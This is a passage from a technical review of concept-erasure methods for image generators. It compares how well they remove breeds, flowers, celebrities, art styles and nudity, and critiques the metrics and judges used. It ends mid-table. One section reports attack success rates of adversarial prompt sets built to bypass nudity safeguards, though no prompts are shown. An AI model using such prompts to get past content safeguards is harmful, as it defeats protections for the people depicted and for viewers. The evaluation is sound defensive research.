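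Removal was incomplete in other cases. The classifier still recognised the target in three of 25 images (12%) for Camellia and four of 25 (16%) for Chesapeake Bay Retriever. With so few images, a result of four in 25 is compatible with a true rate between about 5% and 36%.

The retention score covers every other class, so it measures the effect on neighbours less well than the method's name suggests. If NLCE had destroyed the five breeds closest to the target and left the other 88 untouched, retained accuracy would still be about 95%. Unlike Thakral and colleagues, Shi and colleagues didn't report a separate score for the nearest classes. They also didn't include FADE in their comparison.

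It is also unclear how much an image has to change to count as a removal. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the pictures still looked much like Alpine Sea Holly after NLCE removed it, but the classifier labelled them Mexican aster, clematis or oxeye daisy. They conclude that the model draws neighbouring flowers instead. This fits the worked example for Stage 1, in which the target turns into its neighbour. But a classifier with only flower labels has to give one to every picture, so a distorted sea holly would also get a different label.

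People may judge such pictures differently. In a study with 40 participants, FADE scored only 59.5 on a similar harmonic mean, although its classifier-based scores were between 94 and 99. The gap shows that a high classifier score needn't match what a viewer sees. It doesn't prove that the classifiers were wrong, because most people would find it hard to tell similar breeds apart, even with the real photographs that the participants had for reference.

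### Removing ten at once

NLCE's advantage is much clearer when Shi and colleagues remove ten breeds or ten flowers at once. Each test uses 250 images of the targets, plus 2,100 images of retained breeds in the breed test and 600 of retained flowers in the flower test.

| Method | Target breeds | Retained breeds | $H_o$, breeds | Target flowers | Retained flowers | $H_o$, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
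| MACE | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.0 | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| RECE | 2.0% | 19.5% | 32.6 | 2.0% | 11.3% | 20.3 |
| UCE | 3.6% | 10.2% | 18.5 | 10.4% | 23.3% | 37.0 |
| ESD-u | 19.2% | 27.2% | 40.7 | 32.8% | 29.3% | 40.8 |
| ESD-x | 24.8% | 35.6% | 48.3 | 23.6% | 34.5% | 47.5 |
| NLCE | 26.8% | 91.9% | 81.5 | 24.4% | 91.8% | 82.9 |
| AdaVD | 34.4% | 60.0% | 62.7 | 42.4% | 69.3% | 62.9 |
| SPM | 43.2% | 58.1% | 57.4 | 58.8% | 67.5% | 51.2 |
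| SLD | 70.0% | 64.5% | 41.0 | 53.2% | 73.7% | 57.2 |
| GLoCE | 78.0% | 78.3% | 34.4 | 80.0% | 79.2% | 31.9 |

Most of the other methods hardly distinguish the targets from the classes they should keep. With GLoCE, target breeds and retained breeds are recognisable equally often. With SLD, the retained breeds are degraded slightly more than the targets. MACE, RECE and UCE remove the ten targets almost completely, but they also leave the model unable to draw most of the other classes. AdaVD separates the two groups by about 26 percentage points for both breeds and flowers, while NLCE separates them by 65 points for breeds and 67 for flowers.

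This is strong evidence that NLCE is more selective than the alternatives at their standard settings, but weaker evidence against the methods themselves. Listing the other breeds as retained concepts might have helped UCE, for example, although its edit would probably still have changed close neighbours.

The trade-off for this selectivity is incomplete removal. More than a quarter of the images for the ten target breeds still show the breed that was meant to be erased. That may be acceptable for dogs, but a service that has promised to block ten people or ten brands would need a much lower rate.

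### What the stages and the neighbour term contribute

Shi and colleagues added the stages one by one. On flowers, Stages 2 and 3 each made removal more complete and raised $H_o$, but the images matched their captions slightly less well than with Stage 1 alone. On dogs, Stage 2 removed most of what Stage 1 had missed, and Stage 3 rarely acted, so adding it changed almost nothing.

They describe this as the method adapting to each dataset, but it could also be a weakness. Stage 3 is meant to catch what the earlier stages miss, yet the classifier still found the target in 16% of the images for Chesapeake Bay Retriever. If Stage 3 stays inactive in such a test, its gate isn't opening on the images that need it. The likely cause is that Stages 2 and 3 share a gate. When no token counts as live, or when attention to the live tokens is low, both stages leave the image unchanged, so Stage 3 can't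 remove a target that Stage 2 has failed to detect.

The ablation doesn't include Stage 2 or Stage 3 without Stage 1, and it doesn't isolate the neighbour term. The nearest thing to such a test is a comparison of three values of $\gamma$, with $\beta$ fixed at 1. The results for ten classes were:

| $\gamma$ | Target breeds | Retained breeds | Target flowers | Retained flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
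| 0.8 | 24.8% | 91.90% | 16.0% | 91.83% |
| 1.0 | 26.8% | 91.90% | 24.4% | 91.83% |
| 1.2 | 21.6% | 91.90% | 19.2% | 91.83% |

Retained accuracy stays the same to two decimal places in both datasets as $\gamma$ changes, although it should rise with $\gamma$ if that term protects neighbours. Either $\gamma$ doesn't matter for the retained classes in this range, perhaps because another part of the method leaves their prompts unedited, or Shi and colleagues measured retention once and reused the figure. In their test on celebrities, retention did vary with $\gamma$, but both lowering and raising it could make retention worse.

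Removal doesn't follow the formula either. A larger $\gamma$ restores more of the target, so targets should survive more often, but they survived most often at the middle value. For flowers, the difference between 16.0% and 24.4% is 21 images out of 250, which is probably more than chance. The main results use this middle value, $\gamma = 1$, which was the worst of the three settings for removal, so their lead doesn't come from a favourable choice of $\gamma$.

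The comparison leaves out $\gamma = 0$ for flowers and dogs, so these results don't show that the neighbour term is useless. But they also don't show how much the search for neighbours adds, because the high retention in the ten-class test could come from other parts of NLCE.

FADE's ablation is only a partial substitute. When Thakral and colleagues removed the Welsh springer spaniel without the loss term that preserves neighbours, accuracy on the five nearest breeds fell from 92.6% to 80.2%, and the share of images with the target gone fell from 99.6% to 25.4%. The explicit neighbour term clearly mattered in FADE, even more for removal than for preservation, but FADE's training works too differently from NLCE's formula for the result to transfer.

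### Preparation and time per image

To remove ten concepts, NLCE needed 480 seconds of preparation on an A100 graphics processor and then 5.0 seconds for each image. The search for neighbours probably takes up much of the preparation time, because it generates ten images for every candidate. The dry pass accounts for most of the time per image, which is a little more than twice the 2.2 seconds that ESD takes to run its edited model in the normal way.

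Shi and colleagues point out that NLCE takes less total time to produce ten images, 530 seconds, than any method with gradient training. ESD takes only slightly longer, at 562 seconds, and is faster overall after 22 images. For a service that generates thousands of images, total time would depend almost entirely on the time per image. Among the methods without gradient training, UCE and AdaVD needed no measurable preparation and took 2.3 and 3.0 seconds per image. GLoCE took 780 seconds to prepare, longer than NLCE, but was slightly faster per image. The comparison lists 1,440 seconds of preparation for RECE, which is hard to reconcile with the three seconds that Gong and colleagues reported for their own method.

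### The "Chow" failure

NLCE failed to remove the chow, one of the ten target dog breeds, because the list of neighbours it found for the breed contained no dogs. Instead, the list had Chi-Chi's (a restaurant chain), chuño (a freeze-dried potato), Wee Kim Wee (a former president of Singapore) and Shou Zi Chew (the head of TikTok). The text encoder had apparently picked names that look or sound like "Chow", and the later comparison of images could only rank the candidates already on the list.

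According to Shi and colleagues, these mismatched neighbours left the subspace misaligned. The formula for Stage 1 suggests a more specific explanation. The search picked these names because their embeddings were close to that of "Chow", so they probably span much of the same direction. The $\gamma$ term would then restore most of what $\beta$ removes, as in the example with a single shared direction. If the neighbours had nothing in common with the target, $P_N P_F$ would be close to zero and Stage 1 would remove the target's whole subspace. The chow would then disappear, and the harm should fall on other dogs, which would have no protection.

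Shi and colleagues say this failure inflated the average for the ten breeds, but it can't explain the whole average. Even if all 25 images for "Chow" still showed the dog, the other nine breeds would account for 42 of the 67 surviving images, which is 18.7% of the 225 images generated for those nine.

Searching with "Chow (Dog Breed)" produced a much better list, including the Pomeranian, the Welsh corgi and the rough collie, and removal became more reliable. The correction is easy once someone notices a restaurant chain in the original list, but NLCE has no automatic check for such mismatches. A less obvious one, such as a few relevant dogs among unrelated names, would be easier to overlook.

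## Results for celebrities and artistic styles

Celebrities should suit NLCE better than dog breeds, because a full name is less ambiguous than "Chow" and a face occupies a definite part of the picture. The search for neighbours also works better on people. For Elon Musk, it found Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates, among others.

### Two people in one picture

Shi and colleagues used a test that Lee and colleagues designed for GLoCE. They removed Anna Kendrick, Elon Musk and Bill Clinton, one at a time. For each target, they used 150 prompts, each naming the target and a randomly chosen celebrity who should stay recognisable. They kept a pair only if the GIPHY Celebrity Detector recognised both people with at least 99% confidence in the unmodified model's picture.

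The scoring is strict about both erasure and preservation. A target counts as surviving if it is the detector's top prediction at any confidence, while a partner counts as preserved only if the detector identifies the right person with at least 90% confidence.

Because of the filter, almost every failure must come from the edit. But the filter also excludes pairs whose faces the model draws badly or blends together, and these may be the hardest to edit separately.

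The table gives $H_o$, the harmonic mean of removal and retention, for each target. The last two columns show the published percentages converted to numbers of images and summed over the three targets.

| Method | $H_o$, Kendrick | $H_o$, Musk | $H_o$, Clinton | Targets recognised (of 450) | Partners recognised (of 450) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLCE | 96.91 | 96.55 | 97.66 | 2 | 426 |
| GLoCE | 96.63 | 97.29 | 97.61 | 3 | 428 |
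| SLD | 96.55 | 94.28 | 95.98 | 9 | 420 |
| AdaVD | 84.17 | 91.30 | 90.11 | 0 | 358 |
| MACE | 83.57 | 82.81 | 76.41 | 27 | 321 |
| UCE | 73.41 | 71.81 | 73.95 | 3 | 260 |
| RECE | 63.64 | 39.52 | 33.33 | 1 | 137 |

NLCE has the highest $H_o$ for two of the three targets, but its lead over GLoCE is too small to be meaningful. With 150 images per target, a single image accounts for 0.67 percentage points. Over all three targets, NLCE failed to remove the target in one fewer image than GLoCE but failed to preserve the partner in two more. GLoCE's average $H_o$ is slightly higher, at 97.2 against 97.0 for NLCE.

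NLCE's figures also come from a favourable setting. They match the averages Shi and colleagues list for $\gamma = 0.9$, the best of four values they tried on the same three people. At $\gamma = 1$, their main setting for dogs and flowers, about 11 targets survived and 425 partners remained recognisable, which is close to SLD's result.

NLCE has a small advantage in preserving the rest of the image. As measured by LPIPS, it changed the area outside the target's face less than SLD did for all three targets, and less than GLoCE did for two. Stage 1 alone changed this area least but left some targets recognisable, so the later stages help to remove faces.

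GLoCE's result agrees with Lee and colleagues' own test on celebrities but differs sharply from its failure on dogs. Its gate therefore seems to work much better on faces than on closely related dog breeds.

Like the tests on dogs and flowers, the celebrity test provides little evidence of how well NLCE protects neighbouring concepts. NLCE lists Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama as neighbours of Bill Clinton, but the test pairs celebrities at random.

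### One person at a time

Most other celebrity tests use prompts that name only one person. Wang and colleagues used AdaVD to remove Bruce Lee, Marilyn Monroe and Melania Trump, one at a time. They generated ten images from each of 25 prompt templates for the target and for four people the model should still draw. Upman and colleagues repeated the procedure with CARE, which subtracts a direction adjusted to preserve what the target shares with retained concepts. Lower is better for both the target's CLIP score and the FID of retained people.

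| Person removed | CLIP, unmodified | CLIP, AdaVD | CLIP, CARE | FID for Tom Cruise, AdaVD | FID for Tom Cruise, CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruce Lee | 30.77 | 20.67 | 18.42 | 13.11 | 5.89 |
| Marilyn Monroe | 27.70 | 19.87 | 17.73 | 9.33 | 4.53 |
| Melania Trump | 29.80 | 23.28 | 21.90 | 5.74 | 4.38 |

CARE has the lower CLIP score for all three targets and the lower FID in 11 of the 12 comparisons for retained people. The exception is Anne Hathaway when Melania Trump is the target, with an FID of 6.85 against 6.52. The CLIP scores of the retained people stay within 0.2 points of the unmodified model's, so the strange drops in CARE's results for cartoon characters don't recur.

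Upman and colleagues copied AdaVD's figures from the earlier paper, so small differences are hard to trust. They also ran AdaVD themselves in an ablation with 15 templates, and CARE again did better on both measures. Its CLIP score for Bruce Lee was 17.19, against 18.95 for AdaVD, and its FID for Tom Cruise was 6.53, against 11.72. But AdaVD's own CLIP score differs by 1.7 points between the two runs, nearly as much as the gap between the methods, so the improvement in preservation seems more reliable than the improvement in removal.

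A low CLIP score can also result from a degraded image. Wang and colleagues note that SPM, for instance, sometimes blurred the outline of the face when it removed Marilyn Monroe.

### A hundred people at once

Sun and colleagues tested how far their method, Orthogonal Concept Erasure (OCE), scales. They removed 10, 50 or 100 celebrities at once and checked a separate group of 100 whom the model should keep. They generated 500 images for each group from five prompt templates and again used the GIPHY detector to identify the faces. The FID column compares images generated from ordinary captions before and after removing 100 celebrities.

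| Method | 10 removed: targets recognised | 10 removed: others recognised | 100 removed: targets recognised | 100 removed: others recognised | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 94.4% | 97.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% | – |
| OCE | 0.6% | 96.9% | 3.4% | 94.4% | 18.3 |
| SPEED | 3.2% | 96.5% | 5.2% | 92.7% | 18.4 |
| MACE | 1.9% | 96.7% | 8.0% | 91.6% | 20.9 |
| UCE | 2.5% | 90.9% | 58.7% | 76.8% | 28.1 |
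| RECE | 0.3% | 80.0% | 0.0% | 21.8% | 140.1 |

With ten targets, OCE, SPEED and MACE perform similarly on retention. The differences grow as targets are added, but OCE's lead over SPEED stays modest. At 100 targets, UCE unexpectedly fails to remove most of them, perhaps because so many separate requirements on the same matrices conflict. RECE removes every target but, judging by its FID, degrades ordinary scenes as badly as it degrades images of the retained people. The methods that edit weights by formula have a clearer advantage in running time. OCE took 4.3 seconds to remove 100 people, compared with half an hour for MACE.

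The percentages probably cover only images in which the detector found a face, since most of them aren't multiples of 0.2%, as they would be if all 500 images were counted. If so, images without a detected face count as neither successes nor failures, and the table doesn't show how many there were.

### Why these tests don't give one ranking

OCE's harmonic mean of 98.1 for ten celebrities isn't directly comparable with NLCE's 97.0 for one, even though both are based on the same detector, because prompts that name one person test preservation differently from prompts that name two. When each prompt names only one person, preservation is measured on prompts that don't mention the target, so a method that reacts to the target's name can leave those pictures unchanged. In the two-person test, every prompt includes the target's name, so the method has to remove the target and preserve the other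 person in the same picture.

Three methods preserved other people less well when those people were named alongside the target. UCE kept 90.9% of other people recognisable after Sun and colleagues removed ten celebrities, but only 58% of partners after Shi and colleagues removed one. For MACE, the figures were 96.7% and 71%. AdaVD barely changed retained people in Wang and colleagues' test, but lost a fifth of the partners in Shi and colleagues' test. Different settings may explain part of these gaps, but the main cause is more likely the order of the names. In Shi and colleagues' examples, the target comes first, so the partner's tokens contain some information from the target's name.

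CARE's results can't be placed on either scale, because they are CLIP scores and FID, which don't measure how many faces are recognisable. Neither Upman and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues have tested their methods on two-person prompts. For blocking one person in group pictures, NLCE, GLoCE and SLD have the most relevant evidence. For blocking a long list of names, the evidence favours OCE and SPEED, as long as each prompt names one person.

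### Removing Van Gogh and Kelly McKernan

Yoon and colleagues tested SAFREE on two groups of five artistic styles. The first group has Van Gogh, Picasso, Rembrandt, Andy Warhol and Caravaggio. The second has the contemporary artists Kelly McKernan, Thomas Kinkade, Tyler Edlin and Kilian Eng, plus the manga series *Ajin: Demi-Human*. They used SAFREE to remove Van Gogh's style in the first group and McKernan's in the second. They then used GPT-4o to pick the best match for each image from five names.

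Shi and colleagues used the same two groups to test NLCE but say they used GPT-5 as the judge. Lower values are better in the columns for the target, and higher values are better in the columns for the others.

| Method | Van Gogh recognised | Others in the group | McKernan recognised | Others in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 95% | 95% | 80% | 83% |
| UCE | 95% | 98% | 80% | 81% |
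| RECE | 80% | 93% | 55% | 76% |
| SLD | 95% | 91% | 50% | 79% |
| SAFREE | 35% | 85% | 40% | 78% |
| NLCE | 55% | 97% | 55% | 90% |
| AdaVD | 76% | 86% | 80% | 84% |
| GLoCE | 96% | 90% | 97% | 88% |
| ESD-u | 100% | 98% | 100% | 72% |

Taken at face value, the results show that SAFREE removes both styles more often, while NLCE better preserves the other artists' styles. No method's removal rate for styles comes close to the rates for celebrities.

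Part of that difference comes from the question GPT-4o is asked as the judge. It has to pick one of five names even if the picture has no recognisable style, so random guessing would name the target 20% of the time. The subject of a picture can also suggest the artist, as a field of sunflowers may suggest Van Gogh in any style. SAFREE's 35% could therefore mean that little of the style is left.

The samples are also small, with 20 prompts per artist. If each prompt produced one image, SAFREE left the target recognisable in 15 of 40 images and NLCE in 22, a difference that could be chance. The gap for the other artists, roughly 130 of 160 images against 150, is too large to be chance.

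### Two judges in one table

Shi and colleagues' rows for the unmodified model, UCE, RECE and SLD are identical to those in Yoon and colleagues' table in every column. Shi and colleagues most likely copied these rows, since two different judges would be unlikely to agree so exactly on newly generated pictures. In that case, GPT-4o judged the pictures for these four rows, while GPT-5 judged those for NLCE and the methods that Shi and colleagues ran themselves. Their table doesn't include SAFREE.

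Some of the new rows are hard to reconcile with the copied baseline. The unmodified model's pictures count as McKernan's 80% of the time, but the figure is 97% after GLoCE is used to remove the style and 100% after ESD-u. An edit meant to remove a style is unlikely to make it easier to recognise. More probably, GPT-5 recognises McKernan's work more reliably than GPT-4o and would have given the unmodified model a score close to 100%. The images may also differ. Figures such as 76% and 97% are impossible with 20 pictures, so at least some of the new rows use a different number of pictures.

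This undermines several comparisons. NLCE and RECE both score 55% for McKernan, but if the baseline for NLCE was near 100%, NLCE removed much more of the style than RECE. SLD's apparent lead over NLCE on this artist is doubtful for the same reason. NLCE's 90% for the other contemporary artists is higher than the unmodified model's 83%, which also suggests a more capable judge rather than better pictures. These figures can't establish whether SAFREE or NLCE performs better, because a different judge may account for much of the gap on both measures. NLCE's lead over AdaVD, GLoCE and ESD-u is more reliable, since Shi and colleagues presumably judged all of those in the same way.

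LPIPS measures how much the pictures changed without relying on a judge. SAFREE changed the other artists' pictures by 0.31 in the first group and 0.39 in the second, while NLCE changed them by 0.06 and 0.10. Shi and colleagues describe these values as distances from real artworks, but 0.06 is far too small for that, so they must have compared the pictures with the unmodified model's, as Yoon and colleagues did. Both methods changed the removed artists' pictures by about the same amount, between 0.40 and 0.45. These results are decent evidence that NLCE changes other artists' styles less, even though the judges' scores can't show it.

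SAFREE chooses which tokens to edit by comparing them only with others in the same prompt, which may explain its side effects. When it is removing Van Gogh's style, for example, "Picasso" is probably the word closest to "Van Gogh" in a prompt for a Picasso painting, so SAFREE may well edit it.

### How much other artists' pictures change

Wang and colleagues' style test used ten images from each of 30 templates and included SAFREE, which they ran themselves. Upman and colleagues later added CARE. After the removal of Van Gogh, the results were:

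| Method | CLIP, Van Gogh | FID, Picasso | FID, Monet | FID, Warhol | FID, Caravaggio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 29.2 | – | – | – | – |
| SPM | 24.78 | 62.25 | 32.27 | 58.30 | 61.50 |
| SAFREE | 25.82 | 130.35 | 128.71 | 127.72 | 134.46 |
| AdaVD | 24.87 | 6.82 | 2.66 | 8.36 | 6.84 |
| CARE | 23.63 | 5.86 | 2.44 | 8.59 | 4.80 |

A high FID shows that the pictures changed, but they could still be good imitations of Picasso. The CLIP scores suggest that SAFREE made the imitations worse. Its score for Picasso prompts fell by 3.0 points, almost as much as the 3.4 for Van Gogh, the style it was supposed to remove. With AdaVD, Picasso's score fell by 0.04 and Van Gogh's by 4.3. This is the best evidence that AdaVD can remove one painter's style with little effect on another's.

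It is less certain how thoroughly AdaVD removes styles. It lowered the CLIP score by only 2.1 points for Picasso and 2.7 for Monet, compared with 6.5 to 10.1 for the three celebrities. In Shi and colleagues' test, the judge still recognised Van Gogh in 76% of AdaVD's pictures and McKernan in 80%. AdaVD may therefore preserve other content so well partly because it makes only small changes. By CLIP score, CARE removed Van Gogh and Monet more strongly than AdaVD but did no better on Picasso, where both methods scored 26.99.

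Shi and colleagues report that AdaVD changed other artists' pictures by 0.24 and 0.22 in LPIPS. These figures look wrong beside the results above, because Wang and colleagues' FID implies that the pictures stayed nearly the same. Different samplers could explain the discrepancy. Wang and colleagues generate images with the DPM-Solver sampler in 30 steps. If Shi and colleagues kept that default for AdaVD but used another sampler for the reference pictures, every picture would differ even if AdaVD had edited nothing.

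CLIP scores can't be compared between papers either. For the removal of Van Gogh with MACE, Wang and colleagues report 27.74 and Sun and colleagues 23.49. Sun and colleagues generated 100 images from a single plain prompt, "a painting in the style of" the artist. Their CLIP scores also conflict with the judges' results. GPT-4o recognised Van Gogh as often after UCE's edit as before it, but UCE's CLIP score of 21.22 is practically the same as OCE's 21.08, which would suggest that both remove the style about equally well. Sun and colleagues' table has no CLIP score for the unmodified model, so it isn't clear how far 21 is below the starting point.

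### Why a style suits a spatial gate badly

A gate can open over a celebrity's face and stay closed elsewhere, but a style such as Van Gogh's brushwork covers the whole image. If attention to the style is spread evenly and NLCE's gate has a value of 0.2 everywhere, the second stage leaves 80% of that attention in place and the style hardly weakens.

The third stage has a worse problem because it sets features to zero wherever the gate exceeds a threshold. If the gate is 0.2 everywhere, a threshold of 0.3 erases nothing and a threshold of 0.1 erases the features of the whole picture, so no threshold can remove the brushwork and keep the house.

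GLoCE's results are consistent with this difficulty. The method did about as well as NLCE on faces but left both styles recognisable in nearly every picture. Concept Corrector, too, removed Monet's style much better when its second mask covered the whole picture.

Shi and colleagues leave styles out of their stage-by-stage ablation for this reason, arguing that a style "lacks localized or neighbor-structured semantics". Styles do lack localized semantics, but the claim that they lack neighbours is doubtful. Bae and colleagues found that Van Gogh and Monet share directions in the attention weights, and researchers test Picasso or Monet after removing Van Gogh to see whether related styles survive.

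The omission also leaves it unclear which part of NLCE produces its style result. If the gates contribute little, the result must come mostly from Stage 1, which edits every token in every prompt without regard to location. NLCE would then be removing styles globally, and its advantage over GLoCE would come from having such a stage. Running Stage 1 alone on the same prompts would test this.

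## Results for explicit content, with ordinary and adversarial prompts

A spatial gate should work better on nudity than on a painter's brushwork, because exposed skin occupies a definite part of the picture. The prompts are the harder problem, since many I2P prompts lead to nudity without mentioning it and adversarial prompts are written to disguise the request.

### Ordinary I2P prompts

At its max setting, SLD cut the share of flagged I2P images from 39% to 9% across all seven kinds of harm. Its effect was much smaller in Yoon and colleagues' test, which measured only nudity. The unmodified model produced nudity for 17.8% of the prompts, compared with 11.5% for SLD at max, 10.3% for UCE, 6.4% for RECE and 3.4% for SAFREE.

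Shi and colleagues counted the exposed body parts that NudeNet found, and NLCE reduced the total more than any method they compared it with, though RECE and MACE came close. On 30,000 ordinary captions, NLCE's images had a CLIP score of 29.70 and RECE's had 29.41, which Shi and colleagues present as evidence that NLCE does less damage for about the same removal. The lead is small, since NLCE's own score varied by almost as much, from 29.39 to 29.67, when they changed two of its settings on a sample of 3,000 captions.

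According to its paper, NLCE may leave some nudity in difficult cases because it focuses on regions associated with explicit content rather than changing the whole image. For stronger removal, the paper recommends raising $\beta$ and lowering $\gamma$, so that Stage 1 removes more of the target and adds back less. This is expected to reduce image quality.

Their own test of the settings doesn't support the advice about $\gamma$. They ran NLCE on 400 I2P prompts likely to produce explicit images, with $\beta$ fixed at 1. The table gives the number of body parts NudeNet detected, with counts that leave out armpits, bellies and feet in brackets. A lower token threshold makes NLCE treat more of the prompt's tokens as carriers of the target concept.

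| $\gamma$ | Token threshold 12 | Token threshold 14 | Token threshold 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 (34) | 87 (36) | 92 (40) |
| 0.5 | 67 (28) | 70 (35) | 79 (33) |
| 1 | 73 (32) | 75 (34) | 76 (35) |

Setting $\gamma = 0$ left the most detections at every threshold, although according to the formula it should remove the most content. The differences are modest, and one image can contribute several detections, so chance could account for them. For the more explicit body parts alone, the counts at $\gamma = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ differ by six detections at a threshold of 12 and by one at 14. Either $\gamma$ hardly matters for nudity, or a moderate value works best. Adding back related content may give the model something harmless to draw in place of the target, but this is a guess, because Shi and colleagues don't say which neighbours they used for explicit content.

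The advice about $\beta$ is also hard to follow, because 1 is already the top of the range Shi and colleagues define for it. Lowering the token threshold from 15 to 12 looks more useful, because it reduced detections at all three values of $\gamma$ and lowered the CLIP score by at most 0.24.

### Adversarial prompts

Four sets of adversarial prompts recur in these tests, all intended to produce nudity. The prompts in Ring-A-Bell, UnlearnDiff and MMA-Diffusion suggest nudity more or less indirectly, and those in P4D are designed to bypass existing safeguards. Some adversarial prompts make no sense to a human reader, but the text encoder still turns them into embeddings that lead to nudity.

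On Ring-A-Bell, Shi and colleagues report an attack success rate of 29.6% for NLCE, compared with 83.10% for the unmodified model, 66.20% for SLD, 33.10% for UCE and 13.38% for RECE. They call RECE slightly more robust than NLCE, which understates the gap. The percentages are consistent with a set of 142 prompts, in which case 42 succeeded against NLCE and only 19 against RECE. The difference between NLCE and UCE would then be five prompts, which could easily be due to chance.

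Their table leaves out SAFREE, for which Yoon and colleagues report 11.4% on Ring-A-Bell. They tested it on the other sets too:

| Method | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | P4D | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 17.8% | 83.1% | 69.7% | 98.7% | 95.7% |
| SLD, max | 11.5% | 57.0% | 47.9% | 74.2% | 83.7% |
| UCE | 10.3% | 33.1% | 43.0% | 66.7% | 86.7% |
| RECE | 6.4% | 13.4% | 65.5% | 38.1% | 67.5% |
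| SAFREE | 3.4% | 11.4% | 28.2% | 38.4% | 58.5% |
| MACE | 2.3% | 7.6% | 17.6% | 14.6% | 18.3% |

A good result on I2P is a poor guide to how a method will do against adversarial prompts. SAFREE let nudity through for about one I2P prompt in 30, but for more than half of the adversarial prompts from MMA-Diffusion. Its rule for flagging tokens may be part of the reason, since it can miss a prompt in which every word hints at nudity. MACE, which uses gradient training, was much harder to bypass but changed ordinary images more (an FID of 52.2, against 36.4 for SAFREE).

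SAFREE's 11.4% and NLCE's 29.6% probably come from different sets of prompts. Nine successes out of 79 prompts give 11.4%, but no whole number of successes out of 142 does. The table's comparison of SAFREE with RECE has the same problem, because RECE's 13.4% matches the figure that Shi and colleagues give for 142 prompts.

Indirect evidence suggests that SAFREE is more robust than NLCE. When Kil and colleagues ran SAFREE and RECE on the same 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts, NudeNet flagged 8.9% of the images from each. RECE did much better than NLCE in Shi and colleagues' test, so SAFREE probably would have too.

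### Four ratings instead of two

All these rates depend on a detector that gives a yes-or-no answer. If a method ruins the picture, the detector finds no nudity and the method gets credit for a success. Kil and colleagues therefore had a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, sort each image into one of four categories. For nudity, these are:

| Rating | What the picture shows |
|---|---|
| Not relevant | No human figure |
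| Safe | A person who is fully covered |
| Partial | Some exposure, such as swimwear, lingerie or a topless person wearing bottoms |
| Full | Clear and intentional nudity, such as visible genitals or fully exposed breasts |

Each of the other harms has its own criteria for partial and full. For violence, an unused weapon counts as partial, while a gun aimed at someone counts as full even if there is no blood.

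The safety rate includes partial images, so it can be higher than the share of images free of nudity. The instructions for the two higher ratings also overlap, since a topless person can have fully exposed breasts. The model must choose the milder rating in ambiguous cases, so some topless images may count as safe.

To check the ratings, Kil and colleagues showed 400 images to 20 volunteers and kept the 328 that received at least three votes. The model agreed with the majority on 62.2% of these images when all four categories were kept separate, and on 82.6% when safe and partial were merged. With those two merged, agreement was 93.0% for sexual images and 70.0% for harassment images.

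The model mostly erred by being too strict. It found 32 of the 34 images that people rated as full violations, but it also gave that rating to 53 others. It rated 164 images as safe or partial, while people put 211 in those categories. The published safety rates may therefore be too low overall. The check included images only from the unmodified image generator, SAFREE and EBSG, so the size of the error for UCE or RECE is unknown.

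The "not relevant" rating was the most reliable. The volunteers agreed with all 79 of the model's decisions to use it.

### Safety from irrelevant images

Kil and colleagues then applied these ratings to the adversarial sets. The first three columns of figures are for the 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts.

| Method | Safety rate | Full nudity | No person | Safety rate, MMA-Diffusion | Safety rate, P4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
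| Unmodified model | 45.6% | 50.6% | 3.8% | 35.9% | 25.2% |
| UCE | 46.8% | 49.4% | 3.8% | 34.5% | 33.8% |
| SLD, max | 57.0% | 31.6% | 11.4% | 49.0% | 67.5% |
| RECE | 54.4% | 0.0% | 45.6% | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| SAFREE | 83.5% | 11.4% | 5.1% | 75.4% | 70.9% |
| EBSG | 96.2% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 84.2% | 97.4% |

None of RECE's images on Ring-A-Bell showed full nudity, the best result on that measure. But 36 of the 79 images (45.6%) didn't show a person at all, and neither did 28.5% of its images on P4D. Some of RECE's apparent safety is therefore probably semantic collapse, in which an image passes a safety check only because it no longer shows a recognisable scene.

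The "not relevant" rating for nudity doesn't show how many images collapsed, because a clear picture of a landscape gets the same rating. A service's operators might accept a landscape in response to an adversarial prompt, but the same response would be a serious fault if the method mistook an innocent prompt for a harmful one.

EBSG had the highest safety rate on all four sets, including 97.2% on UnlearnDiff, and very few of its images lacked a person. Over three runs on Ring-A-Bell, EBSG averaged 95.1% and SAFREE averaged 84.8%, with standard deviations of 2.0 and 2.8 points, so the lead doesn't depend on a single run. EBSG also changed ordinary images less than the other methods without gradient training, with an FID of 6.3, compared with 9.0 for SAFREE and 10.3 for RECE.

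Counting only fully covered people as safe changes some of these comparisons. On Ring-A-Bell, EBSG's lead over SAFREE grows, with scores of 89.9% and 49.4%. On MMA-Diffusion, EBSG falls from 84.2% to 66.9% but still scores highest. On UnlearnDiff, RECE overtakes EBSG, 76.8% to 73.9%. MMA-Diffusion remains the hardest set for EBSG, with full nudity in 154 of 1,000 images.

### Errors by the detectors

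NudeNet also makes the opposite mistake and flags harmless images. In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the detector often reported nudity in images that were censored or not explicit. They replaced it with a vision-language model that checks for recognisable explicit nudity. Kil and colleagues give examples of NudeNet flagging swimwear and sports clothing.

Xiang and colleagues stood to benefit from this choice of evaluator. Their method, which uses gradient training, sometimes covers a body with a blur or a texture that looks like censorship. NudeNet may count such an image as a failure, whereas their evaluator counts it as a success. The image shows no explicit nudity, but the blurred patch is still a defect.

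The choice of detector can change the ranking. Kil and colleagues ran NudeNet on the same images they had rated with the vision-language model, using a confidence threshold of 0.8 to limit false alarms. SAFREE combined with Safety-Guided Flow did best by this measure. On P4D, NudeNet flagged 6.0% of that combination's images and 9.3% of EBSG's. The vision-language model classified 25.8% of the combination's images and 2.6% of EBSG's as showing full nudity.

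At least one of the two detectors must therefore be wrong about many of the combination's images. The vision-language model is known to give the "full" rating too often, but its agreement with people was highest for sexual content. NudeNet's scores may also be biased in the combination's favour because, according to Kil and colleagues, the combination uses NudeNet to route its corrections during generation. The same detector would then both guide and score the images, as with Semantic Surgery's feedback loop.

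Published results for Ring-A-Bell vary widely. The table lists the share of images counted as nudity in each test. The two rows for Kil and colleagues use the same images.

| Test | Unmodified | UCE | RECE | SAFREE | NLCE | EBSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
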